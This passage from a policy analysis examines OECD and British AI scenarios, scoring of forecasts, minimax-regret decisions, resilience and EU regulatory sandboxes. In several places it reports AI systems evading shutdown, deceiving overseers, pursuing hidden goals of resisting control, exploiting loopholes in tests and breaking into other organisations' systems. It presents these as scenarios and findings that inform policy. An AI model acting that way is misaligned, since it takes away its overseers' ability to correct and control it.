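METR's software results are least informative about physical tasks. The OECD's own baseline for controlling a simulated robot arm was a task length of 1.8 minutes, doubling every six months. For autonomous driving, it was 93 minutes, doubling only every 20 months. A transport ministry can't infer from either figure what to expect if progress in software has sped up, because robots need data and reliability that better coding may not provide. The Digital-Only AI variant, in which cognitive abilities advance and robots hardly improve, remains entirely possible. A labour ministry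 could therefore plan for rapid change in programming and slow change in nursing or construction.

Progress in social interaction is similarly uncertain. The two middle scenarios both put it at level 3 in 2030, and an AI system's time horizon on software tasks has no bearing on whether it can take part in a meeting of ten people or remember how those people get on with one another.

### The dispute over probabilities

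Hobbs and colleagues left out probabilities because AI's future is uncertain, which their experts attributed partly to developments nobody had thought of. The experts also disagreed widely. The scenarios don't cover every possibility, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. If, for example, rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau fits none of the four, their probabilities would leave out that outcome.

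One of forecasters' two main objections is that nobody can score scenarios that have no probabilities attached. A common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 70% chance gets 0.09, and someone who gave it 20% gets 0.64. Over many questions, the scores show whose judgement to trust. The OECD's four scenarios can't be tested this way, and they run from a plateau to superintelligence, so almost any outcome will fall within their range.

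The other objection is that a government can't prepare equally for everything. Suppose a programme costs €20 million and would save €200 million, but only if progress accelerates. On this simple calculation, it is worth paying for if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. Calling acceleration "plausible" doesn't help the finance ministry decide, because the word could mean 2% or 40%. The ministry doesn't need a precise number, however. If one expert says 15% and another says 50%, both estimates justify the programme.

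Forecasts of METR's time horizon can be checked against new results, but they can also go out of date within months. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Readers could see what she had believed, what had changed her mind and when. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of the project's forecasters likewise shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months as new results arrived.

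The OECD could use the same episode in its defence. Cotra, a specialist who now works at METR, was forecasting one well-defined number less than a year ahead. If she lost confidence in her range within two months, a forecast of nine abilities almost five years ahead deserves very little trust. A published figure would also have seemed more authoritative than the knowledge behind it justified.

By November, however, the measured horizon was 27 hours, close to Cotra's original estimate and well inside her range. Her first forecast now looks good, and her March correction looks excessive. This is uncertain because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and 27 hours on the new tasks may not be comparable to 27 hours on those used in January. Forecasts can be scored only if the measure stays the same, which is very hard to ensure when models outgrow their tests within months.

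On balance, the OECD had good reasons not to publish a single probability for each scenario, since an average across nine people who disagree about how AI works would have been nearly meaningless. The interview questions listed in the paper cover what the experts expected and what evidence supported it, but not how likely they thought any outcome was. Despite the experts' disagreement, the OECD could have asked each of them privately for probabilities and published the spread. It was already familiar with this idea, as the Hypermind exercise of 2024 shows.

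The paper gives no numerical probabilities, but it reports near the end that the experts leaned towards the two middle scenarios, which is a rough judgement of likelihood. The executive summary leaves this out and says that the experts agreed all four scenarios were possible. A minister who reads only the summary may reasonably conclude that a stall and superintelligence are equally likely, which is not what the experts expected.

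Interim milestones would have avoided some of the dispute. The OECD could have written in February 2026 that a software horizon above 10 hours by the end of the year, on METR's current tasks, would count strongly against the Progress Stalls scenario. It could have done this without assigning a probability or getting the experts to agree about 2030. Officials would then have known months before November that one of their four scenarios needed replacing, at least for software.

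## Choosing policy for transformative AI without probabilities

A government that has several AI scenarios but no probabilities for them still has to choose a policy. The choice is hardest for transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, because some of the possible harms would be irreversible. The OECD and the British government both recommend stress-testing, or checking how a policy would perform in each scenario. This is a good way to find the conditions under which a policy fails, but a government can't use it to rank policies without some idea of how much harm each failure would do. The OECD's AI scenarios describe what AI could do but don't include estimates of the resulting damage.

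### Stress-testing and the 2025 toolkit

Officials usually design a policy for the world as they know it. The UK government's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) warns that such policies can limit later choices and leave a government constantly responding to change.

The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* (2025) explains how to test plans against different futures. It describes 25 hypothetical disruptions, in fields from the environment to geopolitics, that could change the conditions for policy between 2030 and 2050. The OECD identified them through research, workshops and expert consultations. Users follow a five-step process in which they question their assumptions, create scenarios, stress-test their strategies and draw up an action plan.

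Suppose a health ministry plans to replace the nurses on its telephone advice line with an AI system. The plan may assume that the ministry can always buy the service at about today's price. That assumption could fail in a future where two foreign companies dominate the market, and the ministry would then have no nurses to answer calls. It might therefore keep a small team trained to do so, which costs little if prices stay low and is very useful if they rise.

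A ministry can do all this without AI specialists, which is the toolkit's main attraction. Its horizon of 2030 to 2050 makes sense for pensions or flood defences but is less suitable for AI. That period starts where the OECD's AI scenarios end, and a ministry writing AI rules now has to plan for the years before 2030 first. It would need to combine the toolkit's method with scenarios for those years.

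### Futures of global AI governance

In October 2024 the OECD used a set of scenarios called "Futures of Global AI Governance" to get governments talking about AI governance. Its Global Strategy Group, a forum on the organisation's long-term direction, met for a day and a half with Canada and Greece as co-chairs. According to the OECD (2024), the first part of the meeting included countries applying for membership, other non-members, and business and trade union representatives. The members then met without them to consider what the scenarios meant for the OECD.

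The OECD (2024) derived the four scenarios mainly from a grid with two dimensions, "safety and responsibility" and "inclusion and access". In the ideal scenario, global governance achieves both, and trustworthy AI benefits everyone. In two more, governance achieves one at the expense of the other. For example, AI might be safe but available mainly to rich countries, or available everywhere but poorly controlled. In the worst scenario, governance achieves neither.

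These scenarios are hard to use for stress-testing because they describe how well governments have done rather than the conditions governments will face. A minister learns little from testing a safety law against a scenario in which AI is already safe. The grid is better suited to backcasting, in which officials start from a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it.

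Even for that purpose, the ideal scenario may be too easy to agree on. Open-weight models, for example, which anyone can download and modify, give countries without their own AI companies access to the technology, but users can also remove their safeguards. Two delegates could both endorse safe and inclusive AI and still disagree about whether a company should release such a model, so a useful exercise would have to make them choose between safety and inclusion where the two conflict.

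### Britain's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the fullest example of a government building AI scenarios for its own departments. The office, which advises the British government on science, published it on 15 June with help from the AI Security Institute and the science ministry. It updates scenarios the office developed in 2023.

For the first set, the office consulted more than 70 experts and identified five critical uncertainties, factors that are both very important and very hard to predict. Taking two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that seemed incoherent or implausible, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition uses much the same method but treats job losses separately from adoption, which makes six uncertainties, each with a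 scale from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score isn't always good. A 5 for security means that AI systems act as intended and stay under human control, but a 5 for job displacement means that they mostly replace workers. Even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of 2026, so the British set has no equivalent of the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario.

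The most useful comparisons are between scenarios with the same capability score. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. Defences against misuse generally keep pace with attacks in Slow Burn but generally don't in Open Frontier, because open-weight models there have nearly caught up with the best closed ones and are harder to monitor. Some AI systems in Open Frontier also escape their operators' control, accumulate resources and evade shutdown. A department therefore can't assume that slow progress would prevent serious security problems.

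In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI is equally capable and can do most of what a remote worker can. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate many jobs that can be done remotely from 2029 onwards, unemployment reaches recession levels and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. The OECD's four scenarios are much less helpful for comparing outcomes at the same level of capability, since they differ mainly in how capable AI becomes.

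In Take-Off, the most alarming scenario, the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. During training they acquired hidden goals of resisting control and gaining influence, and by 2030 they control critical systems. Developers dismiss the warning signs because the United States and China are in an arms race. In its outlook to 2040, the office writes that AI systems could go to extreme lengths to keep or gain power, which at worst could threaten human existence.

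### An illustrative stress test

Suppose the British government relies on voluntary agreements that let its experts test leading American models before release. The table shows this policy under each of the five scenarios.

| Scenario | How the agreements perform |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | They cover most leading models, but Chinese models are increasingly competitive |
| Open Frontier | They miss many important models, because developers in several countries compete at the frontier |
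| Augmented Growth | They work well alongside standards that Britain shares with its allies |
| Transformation Economy | They need to cover only two dominant companies, but Britain has little leverage if one refuses |
| Take-Off | A partnership between the US government and companies controls access, Britain gets only limited access months later, and the AI deceives its overseers |

The agreements fail in Open Frontier and Take-Off, but for different reasons. To prepare for Open Frontier, Britain would need to test models after release and cope with dangerous ones that can't be withdrawn. For Take-Off, it would need an access agreement with the US government while it still had something to offer in return, and ways of examining a model that don't depend on the model behaving honestly in tests. Officials can't tell from the table how to divide a limited budget between the two.

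The British set also lacks a scenario in which AI outperforms experts but stays under control. Take-Off is its only scenario with a capability score above 3, and it has the lowest possible security score. If a plan fails in Take-Off, officials will have to work out for themselves whether the cause is the AI's ability, its hidden goals or the arms race.

### Did any policy change?

There is little evidence that these exercises changed any policy. In her foreword to the 2026 edition, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that departments have used the earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, but she doesn't name one that anyone changed or dropped as a result. The OECD says the October 2024 meeting produced practical insights and helped shape its own direction on AI, but it doesn't identify a decision in its summary either. The meeting took place under the Chatham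 House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. That probably made the discussion franker, but also makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether a government changed its position.

Later events don't settle the question. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, wanted the country to take a lead in dealing with AI's threats. His call fits the more dangerous British scenarios, but earlier public warnings of an extinction-level event could explain it just as well.

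The OECD's wider research gives little reason to expect unreported successes. Tõnurist and Orlik write in *Towards anticipatory governance guidelines for public sector organisations* that systematic use of anticipatory governance is not widespread among governments, and that its processes are not connected closely enough with policy development. Still, a scenario can influence a decision without anyone recording it, for example when an official drops a weak proposal after a workshop and never writes down why.

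### Minimax regret

After a stress test, a ministry has a list of strengths and weaknesses for each policy. To choose between the policies, it also needs a decision rule. One rule that works without probabilities is minimax regret, which the American statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1951. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much worse it performs than the best policy for that scenario. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

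The following example uses made-up numbers. A government can wait, monitor AI developers while holding standby powers, or require licences for powerful models now. The costs include the burden of each policy and the harm it fails to prevent.

| Cost | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Monitor with standby powers | 2 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| License now | 10 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

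If progress stalls, waiting is the best option because it costs nothing. Licensing costs 10 in that scenario, so its regret is 10. If progress accelerates, licensing has the lowest cost, 12, so monitoring has a regret of 8 and waiting a regret of 28.

| Regret | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 5 | 28 | 28 |
| Monitor with standby powers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | **8** |
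| License now | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Monitoring wins because it is never far from the best choice, although it would be a clear mistake if progress accelerated. A more cautious rule would compare only the highest cost of each option, which is 40 for waiting, 20 for monitoring and 12 for licensing. Licensing would then win, because this rule leaves out how much a government could have saved if the worst never happened.

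Now suppose that acceleration would do five times as much damage. The figures in the last column become 200, 100 and 60, and monitoring's largest regret rises to 40. Licensing's stays at 10, so licensing is the better choice. The two options are equal if the damage rises by a quarter, and licensing is better if it rises by any more than that.

The decision therefore depends on how bad the worst case would be, which can't be estimated from scenarios that describe only AI capabilities. A system that scores high on problem solving could lead to cures for many diseases or to a disaster. The OECD analysed future risks and benefits in an earlier report, *Assessing potential future AI risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, but a ministry would have to work out for itself which harms belong in which scenario and how large they might be.

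The result also depends on which scenarios are in the table. METR's measurements have made a stall implausible for software, so a ministry might reasonably remove that column. The largest regret for licensing would then fall from 10 to 4, and licensing would beat monitoring at the original costs. An official using the British set, which has no stalled scenario, could therefore recommend licensing while one using the OECD's four scenarios could recommend monitoring, even if they agreed on every cost in the scenarios the two sets share.

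Another awkward property of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option is selected. Suppose a minister proposes a complete pause in AI development that would cost 30, 20, 15 and 8 in the four scenarios. The pause is rejected because its largest regret is 30. But it lowers the best available cost under acceleration from 12 to 8, which raises monitoring's largest regret from 8 to 12. Licensing, still at 10, is now selected instead. It seems odd that a government should prefer licensing to monitoring because somebody suggested a pause, so officials should use the rule to explore a decision rather than to make it.

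Rough probabilities would provide a check. If the three slower scenarios are equally likely, licensing has a lower average loss than monitoring once the chance of acceleration exceeds about 35%. If acceleration is five times as damaging as assumed, the threshold falls to just under 10%.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI for policymakers, brought the OECD's scenarios to a wider audience. More than 100 experts guided it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

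Bengio's team worked with the OECD to include the four scenarios in the chapter on AI capabilities. The team uses them to illustrate how governments could underestimate abilities that are emerging quickly or overreact to technical advances that may never have much practical use. It concludes that planning for several scenarios is essential.

On its web page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which also promotes the scenario paper, the OECD credits the paper with contributing to the review's "safety assessment". This is generous, because the scenarios are about capabilities, while cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control are covered in the next chapter. The review is also not independent confirmation that the scenarios are sound, because seven of the nine experts the OECD interviewed for them also worked on the review, Bengio as chair and six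 as senior advisers.

Alongside the scenarios, the review by Bengio and colleagues reports forecasts with probabilities, which the OECD left out. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. This outcome is close enough to the OECD's Progress Accelerates scenario to illustrate how such a disagreement could affect policy, though the two aren't identical. In the example with the more damaging acceleration, licensing would be the better choice at 20% and monitoring at 8%. With the original costs, monitoring would be better at either probability, so the government could ignore the disagreement.

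The central problem Bengio and colleagues describe is the evidence dilemma. AI is improving quickly, but evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. This closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma, except that delay could be dangerous even if the technology remained easy to change, because the harm might occur before governments act.

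Waiting may also bring less evidence than governments expect. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. A government that waits for more test results could therefore still not understand the risk any better.

Some companies have already acted without conclusive evidence. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The decision seems right for harm on that scale, since companies can adjust the safeguards later but could not reverse an epidemic.

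But "we can't rule it out" is a dangerous standard to apply to every possible harm, because it would give a government a reason to forbid almost anything. Nobody can rule out that an AI tutor will damage children's concentration, or that banning it will hold them back. The standard makes more sense for harms that are very severe and have a believable cause, particularly when officials can relax the precaution later.

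### Resilience and irreversible harm

*A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers wrote with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila, offers another response to the dilemma. According to the OECD blog post that introduced it on 4 December 2026, governments should rely less on predicting the probability and impact of each risk and do more to make society resilient. Building resilience means reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and preserving the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves.

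The post uses cyberattacks to explain why this might help. Experts may know that AI can assist with certain parts of an attack but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across the economy. A hospital can still prepare by fixing known flaws in its software, separating its networks so that an intruder in the billing system can't reach the intensive care unit, and training staff to work without computers for a few days. These measures would be useful in all the British scenarios, and they help whether the disruption is caused by a criminal, an escaped AI agent or a failed update.

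Resilience measures tend to have low regret because they are rarely useless. But they cost money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. A hospital that prepares for two days without computers will spend much less than one that prepares for two months. The choice again depends on how bad an attack could be and, at least roughly, how likely it is.

Governments also have a reason to start soon. The share of firms in OECD countries that use AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to the same post. As people come to depend on AI for more tasks, a failure can disrupt more of their work. Even in Augmented Growth, the most reassuring of the British scenarios, many workers need AI to do their jobs properly and struggle when the systems go down. Preserving a skill while people still have it will cost a ministry less than restoring it ten years later.

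The main objection is that resilience presumes a society able to recover. A hospital can restore its records from a backup after an attack, and a country can rebuild after a recession. Neither is possible if people are extinct or have permanently lost control to AI systems. Resilience also depends on learning from failures, and after an irreversible failure there would be no chance to apply the lessons. In Take-Off, the AI sabotages developments that could limit its autonomy, so it could also interfere with the institutions meant to organise the recovery.

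The research organisation RAND argues in reply that resilience becomes more important as AI risks become more severe, more systemic and more likely to spread. In favourable futures, resilience may mainly protect a company's profits, while in adverse ones the ability to withstand and recover from disruption could determine whether an organisation or even a nation survives. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks resilience is only for minor problems, but it doesn't fully answer the objection because RAND still assumes that something is left to recover.

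A better reply is that many resilience measures take effect before a catastrophe is complete. An AI system that escaped its developers would probably need computers to run on, money and access to other people's networks. Secure software, checks on large purchases of computing power and isolated control systems for power stations would each hinder it, and might turn an irreversible disaster into a serious but short disruption. On this view, reducing vulnerabilities and limiting the spread of harm count as prevention, and only part of the guide's programme depends on recovery.

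How much this helps depends on how capable the AI is. In Open Frontier, rogue systems are still worse than skilled people at strategy, so good defences could be decisive. In Take-Off, the AI is substantially better than people at cybersecurity and hides what it is doing. Defences might then only delay harm, and the delay would help only if people noticed the danger and could still shut the system down. Besides preparing hospitals, a government therefore has to decide whether developers may build or deploy such a system.

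Minimax regret gives little guidance on that decision. If the pause from the earlier example is among the options and the costs of acceleration are ten times the original ones, the largest regret is 40 for licensing and 30 for the pause, so the rule selects the pause. If the harm has no upper limit, the rule always selects whichever option does best under acceleration, however expensive that option is in the other scenarios and however unlikely acceleration is. Whoever decides that such a scenario is plausible enough to include has in effect chosen the policy. To avoid this, a government would have to estimate at least roughly how likely the catastrophe is, or openly decide how much it is willing to give up to avoid one whose probability it doesn't know.

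## Regulatory sandboxes and rules designed to be revised

Governments that can't predict how AI will develop can at least write rules that are easy to change. The OECD calls this approach agile regulation. The best-known tool for it is the regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Sandboxes have probably helped some companies raise money and understand the law. There is much less evidence that they lead to better rules, and they are poorly suited to the most capable AI models, which can cause harm before there is a product to test.

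### What the 2021 Recommendation asks for

Governments often leave a rule unchanged for years, which is risky for AI because a fixed number, such as a threshold of computing power, can soon be out of date. Under the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021), countries agree to monitor and revise their rules as evidence arrives. This Recommendation, like the one on AI, is a political commitment without legal force. The 2024 framework made agile regulation one of its five elements.

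Much of the Recommendation reappears in that framework, including repeated reviews of rules, early public engagement, horizon scanning, outcome-based rules and supervised trials. The Recommendation also calls for ministries and regulators to work together more closely, including on cross-border investigations, and to base enforcement on data about where the risks are. The details are in the OECD's *Practical Guidance on Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation*, which a committee can update without asking the Council to amend the Recommendation.

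The Recommendation also supports voluntary codes, provided that governments can monitor the results. This condition is sensible but may not be enough, because monitoring does not stop a company from leaving a code. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* notes that the social network X left the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023.

The OECD's Regulatory Policy Committee had to report to the Council by October 2026 on how far countries had carried out the Recommendation. No such report seems to be public yet. The nearest substitute is *Regulating for the future*, a chapter of the OECD's 2025 review of regulation. It says that regulators have often had a "regulate-and-forget mindset", and that the OECD's reviews of 2015, 2018 and 2021 all found that members lagged in evaluating rules after adopting them. This is a serious weakness for agile regulation, because a government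 can't sensibly revise a rule without knowing how well it has worked.

The OECD examined 14 proposals for AI-specific regulation and found that their drafters widely recognised the need for later evaluation, which may lead to better rules. The OECD says that whether governments will actually carry out these evaluations needs checking in practice.

### A sandbox from application to exit

*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea of a regulatory sandbox to Britain's regulation of financial technology in 2016. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), developed with Croatia's economy ministry, explains how to run one.

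Suppose a start-up wants to test an AI system that approves small loans on its own by analysing how applicants spend their money, but the law requires a bank employee to make each decision. The regulator must first decide whether a sandbox is the right tool and whether it has the legal power to relax the rule. The clearest basis for that power is an experimentation clause, a provision that allows temporary exemptions.

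To be eligible, the start-up has to show that its product goes beyond what is already on the market, that it would benefit borrowers or society, and that the current rule hinders it. The start-up also submits a plan with objectives, measures of success and ways to limit the risks.

The regulator and the start-up then agree on a detailed testing plan and sign a legal document. They might limit the test to 500 borrowers and loans of €1,000, set up compensation for anyone the system wrongly refuses, and stop the test if complaints exceed an agreed number. The OECD recommends checking that any result would let the regulator decide what to do next. Tests can last from eight weeks to several years, though Perset and colleagues give about six months as typical.

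Before the test begins, the start-up should collect baseline data, such as how often bank staff refuse applicants from poorer districts. Without this data, nobody can tell whether the AI system is fairer than the staff. During the test, the start-up reports complaints and safety problems and shares raw data where possible. The regulator meets the start-up regularly, and more often if the risks are high. Either side can end the test early.

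Afterwards, an evaluation report covers whether the test met its aims, whether the data were good enough to support a conclusion, what went wrong and which rules might need to change. For complex cases the OECD suggests an independent evaluator, such as a university.

A successful test only means that the test ran as planned. The regulator can still ban the product because of its wider effects on society. It can also approve the product under the existing rules, or approve it only if the company changes the product or the government changes a rule.

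Changing the rule is the hardest part. In the example, a minister would have to accept the recommendation to drop the bank employee, and the government would then have to draft the change and consult on it in the usual way. The OECD says that sandboxes rarely lead to immediate new regulation and tend instead to lead to changes in guidance and advice. A sandbox can therefore help a government discover sooner that a rule is wrong, but it does little to speed up the law-making that follows.

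### Benefits, problems and evidence

In their report on AI, Perset and colleagues list benefits and problems for each of the groups involved.

| Group | Main benefits | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Evidence for long-term policy and for adjusting rules that hold back innovation or create risks | Too little technical expertise, and AI products that involve several fields |
| Companies | Faster approval, clearer rules and better access to capital | Few places and selection criteria that are hard to understand |
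| Consumers | More AI products, some of them safer | Harm if the sandbox or its safeguards work badly |

The toolkit adds that sandboxes can distort competition and create extra rules. The distortion seems hard to avoid when places are limited, because a company that gets in receives months of free advice from its regulator while its rivals do not.

The best evidence that sandboxes benefit companies concerns access to capital. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues studied companies that entered Britain's financial sandbox. After entry, these companies raised about 15% more capital than companies that did not enter, and were 50% more likely to raise any.

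The regulator may have picked companies that investors would have liked anyway. To check for this, Cornelli and colleagues compared participants with similar companies that never entered, and early participants with companies that the regulator admitted later. The results held up. The second comparison is especially useful because the regulator had judged both groups good enough to admit.

The OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* (2023) counts increased investment in financial start-ups among the positive effects of sandboxes. This investment helps the start-ups, but it doesn't show that the rules got better or that customers were safer. Investors care whether a company will be allowed to operate and can make money, so they might be just as willing to invest if the regulator had become too lenient.

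The evidence on AI sandboxes consists mostly of individual findings. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* summarises a November 2025 webinar with officials and experts from seven countries. In a Singapore pilot, 17 organisations that use AI worked with 16 specialist testers. One chatbot handled questions in English safely but leaked confidential information when testers asked in Mandarin. This finding is valuable to anyone who runs a chatbot in several languages, but a company could have paid for the same test without a sandbox.

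Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 and admitted 12 high-risk AI systems, according to Marcelin. In December 2025 the Spanish authority drew on that experience to publish guidelines on complying with the EU's AI Act. This fits the toolkit's observation that sandboxes mostly change guidance. The guidelines may save other companies a good deal of time, but they explain an existing law and don't help legislators judge whether it is a good one.

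Even Korea, which has run regulatory experiments in many sectors, has difficulty turning the results into better rules. The OECD acknowledges that the impact of AI sandboxes is hard to measure, and suggests tracking how quickly compliant products reach the market, how clear the rules are and whether laws or standards change. These measures would help, though counting changed laws would not show whether the changes were improvements.

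Britain's Financial Conduct Authority now also offers AI Live Testing, in which it supports financial companies that try out AI in real markets. The OECD's *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* reports that many of those involved find it hard to say how human oversight should work in practice, and that others struggle to set thresholds for fairness. How much the regulator can learn from live testing depends partly on these problems. A test can produce excellent data on how an AI system treats loan applicants, but someone still has to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

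### The European Union's postponed deadline

The AI Act originally required each EU country to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, in which only Spain had a working sandbox. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans.

The EU then amended the act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which it published nine days before the deadline. The amended provision, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, gives countries until 2 August 2027 to set up a sandbox, alone or with others, or to join an existing one that gives them equivalent coverage.

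The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards were late. One large group of these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 and the rest from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in *AI Act* (2025) by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS).

Sandboxes that open late can't do much to improve the rules for high-risk systems before they take effect. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, the first of these rules will apply four months later, before a typical six-month test has finished. The country's first annual report on the sandbox, which must include any lessons for revising the act, will be due only from August 2028. By then all the high-risk rules should be in force. Late sandboxes can still help companies comply and inform later amendments.

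The act's sandboxes also differ from the toolkit's standard model in that their main legal benefit for a company is protection from fines, not a general exemption from the rules. A company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the act, but it remains liable for any damage to third parties. This seems a reasonable compromise for high-risk systems, because people harmed during testing can still seek compensation. The company also receives an exit report that may speed up its product's approval.

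EU member states have also agreed on common principles for sandboxes in general, as The Brussels Times reported on 4 December in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are in a non-binding recommendation that the European Commission proposed in September. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Such simplification would require governments to act on what they learn from their sandboxes, which has been the difficult step so far.

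### Why the most capable models fit badly

The loan system in the example has one purpose and a known group of users. If it goes wrong, the start-up can easily switch it off and bank staff can take over. Most of the sandbox procedure depends on these features, because they allow a regulator to write down in advance what will happen, to whom and for how long.

Regulatory sandboxes are poorly suited to general-purpose models. People use the same model to write software, give medical advice and run other programs, so a six-month test can cover only a small part of what it will later do. Some of the most serious risks also appear before release. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems during the companies' own security tests. A sandbox for finished products would have come too late to prevent these break-ins, and stopping the tests would not have undone them.

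The AI Act's sandboxes could in principle start earlier, because Article 57 covers development and training as well as testing. But participation is voluntary, and each company agrees on a plan for a particular AI system before that system goes on the market or into service. A model that a company uses only for its own research would be hard to fit into such a plan, however capable the model was.

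The amended act lets the EU's AI Office set up its own sandbox for systems it directly supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This is an improvement, since the office also supervises the underlying models and could combine what it learns about both. However, the sandbox is optional for both the office and companies, and it would still test systems built on the models rather than the models themselves.

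Supervising such tests would also require rare skills. Participants in the OECD's webinar asked how public institutions could build the expertise to supervise sandboxes for frontier-level systems, and the OECD lists this as an open question. A regulator that can't understand a model's behaviour would have to rely on the developer to explain it.

*Testbed Europe* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, argues that the AI Act treats AI as a product but also creates a space for continual experimentation, which makes the regulatory environment less stable. Some instability is unavoidable if rules are to improve. The more serious problem is that a regulator who can correct a mistake involving 500 small loans may not be able to correct one involving a model that can escape its test environment.

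Sandboxes could be more useful here for testing rules than for testing models. The toolkit allows for sandboxes that regulators start themselves to try out a different rule or method of enforcement. For example, the AI Office could ask a few developers to report every near miss in their internal tests for six months. It would learn whether the reports arrived on time, whether its staff could understand them and whether they revealed weak safeguards. The trial would show whether a duty to report near misses was practical before the EU imposed one on everybody, although it would not keep a dangerous model contained.

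### The risk of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. In a sandbox, officials work unusually closely with a few companies for months, learn much of what they know about the technology from them, and may start to see a company's success as their own. The OECD's 2021 Recommendation acknowledges that flexible rules may mean more discretion and case-by-case trade-offs. Under the AI Act, authorities must use their discretion in sandbox projects "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI".

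Competition between countries could add to the pressure. Marcelin warns that companies may deliberately choose less strict sandboxes, and the OECD calls a similar practice "jurisdiction hopping". A government that wants to attract AI companies then has a reason to be lenient. The AI Act may make this worse, because the authorities and testing bodies that later check a product must take its exit report "positively into account". Article 57 does not limit this to bodies in the country that ran the sandbox, so an overly favorable report from one country could help a weak product pass checks in another.

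The argument that sandboxes lead to regulatory capture is mostly about incentives, and few AI sandboxes have run long enough to show whether capture is common. Close contact with companies also has advantages. A regulator that has watched a loan system operate for six months will probably write better guidance than one that has only read the company's description of it.

Several safeguards already exist. The toolkit recommends deciding in advance how to measure success, publishing data and reports, and using outside evaluators for complex tests. The European Union's AI Act requires data protection authorities to take part when a system uses personal data. If a company can't adequately reduce a significant risk, the national authority can suspend the test and must then tell the AI Office. Article 58 of the Act also requires the European Commission to set common principles for matters such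 as eligibility and selection, which should make it harder for countries to compete by being lenient.

Sandboxes are weakest on transparency. According to the OECD, companies and regulators normally draw up testing plans in strict confidence. In the EU, authorities must publish annual reports or summaries of them, but an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. Even the Commission needs the company's consent to read it. The people with most reason to object to a lenient test, such as applicants the loan system refused, may therefore never see the regulator's assessment. The OECD's webinar also left open what role civil society should play.

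One remedy would be to require companies, as a condition of entry, to agree to a public summary of the exit report that leaves out trade secrets. This might put off some companies. Korea's experience suggests that very strict requirements discourage small companies in particular, so regulators should keep the summary short. A few pages on what the company tested, whom it affected and what went wrong seem a fair exchange for months of official advice and protection from fines.

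## The criticism that foresight produces process without commitments

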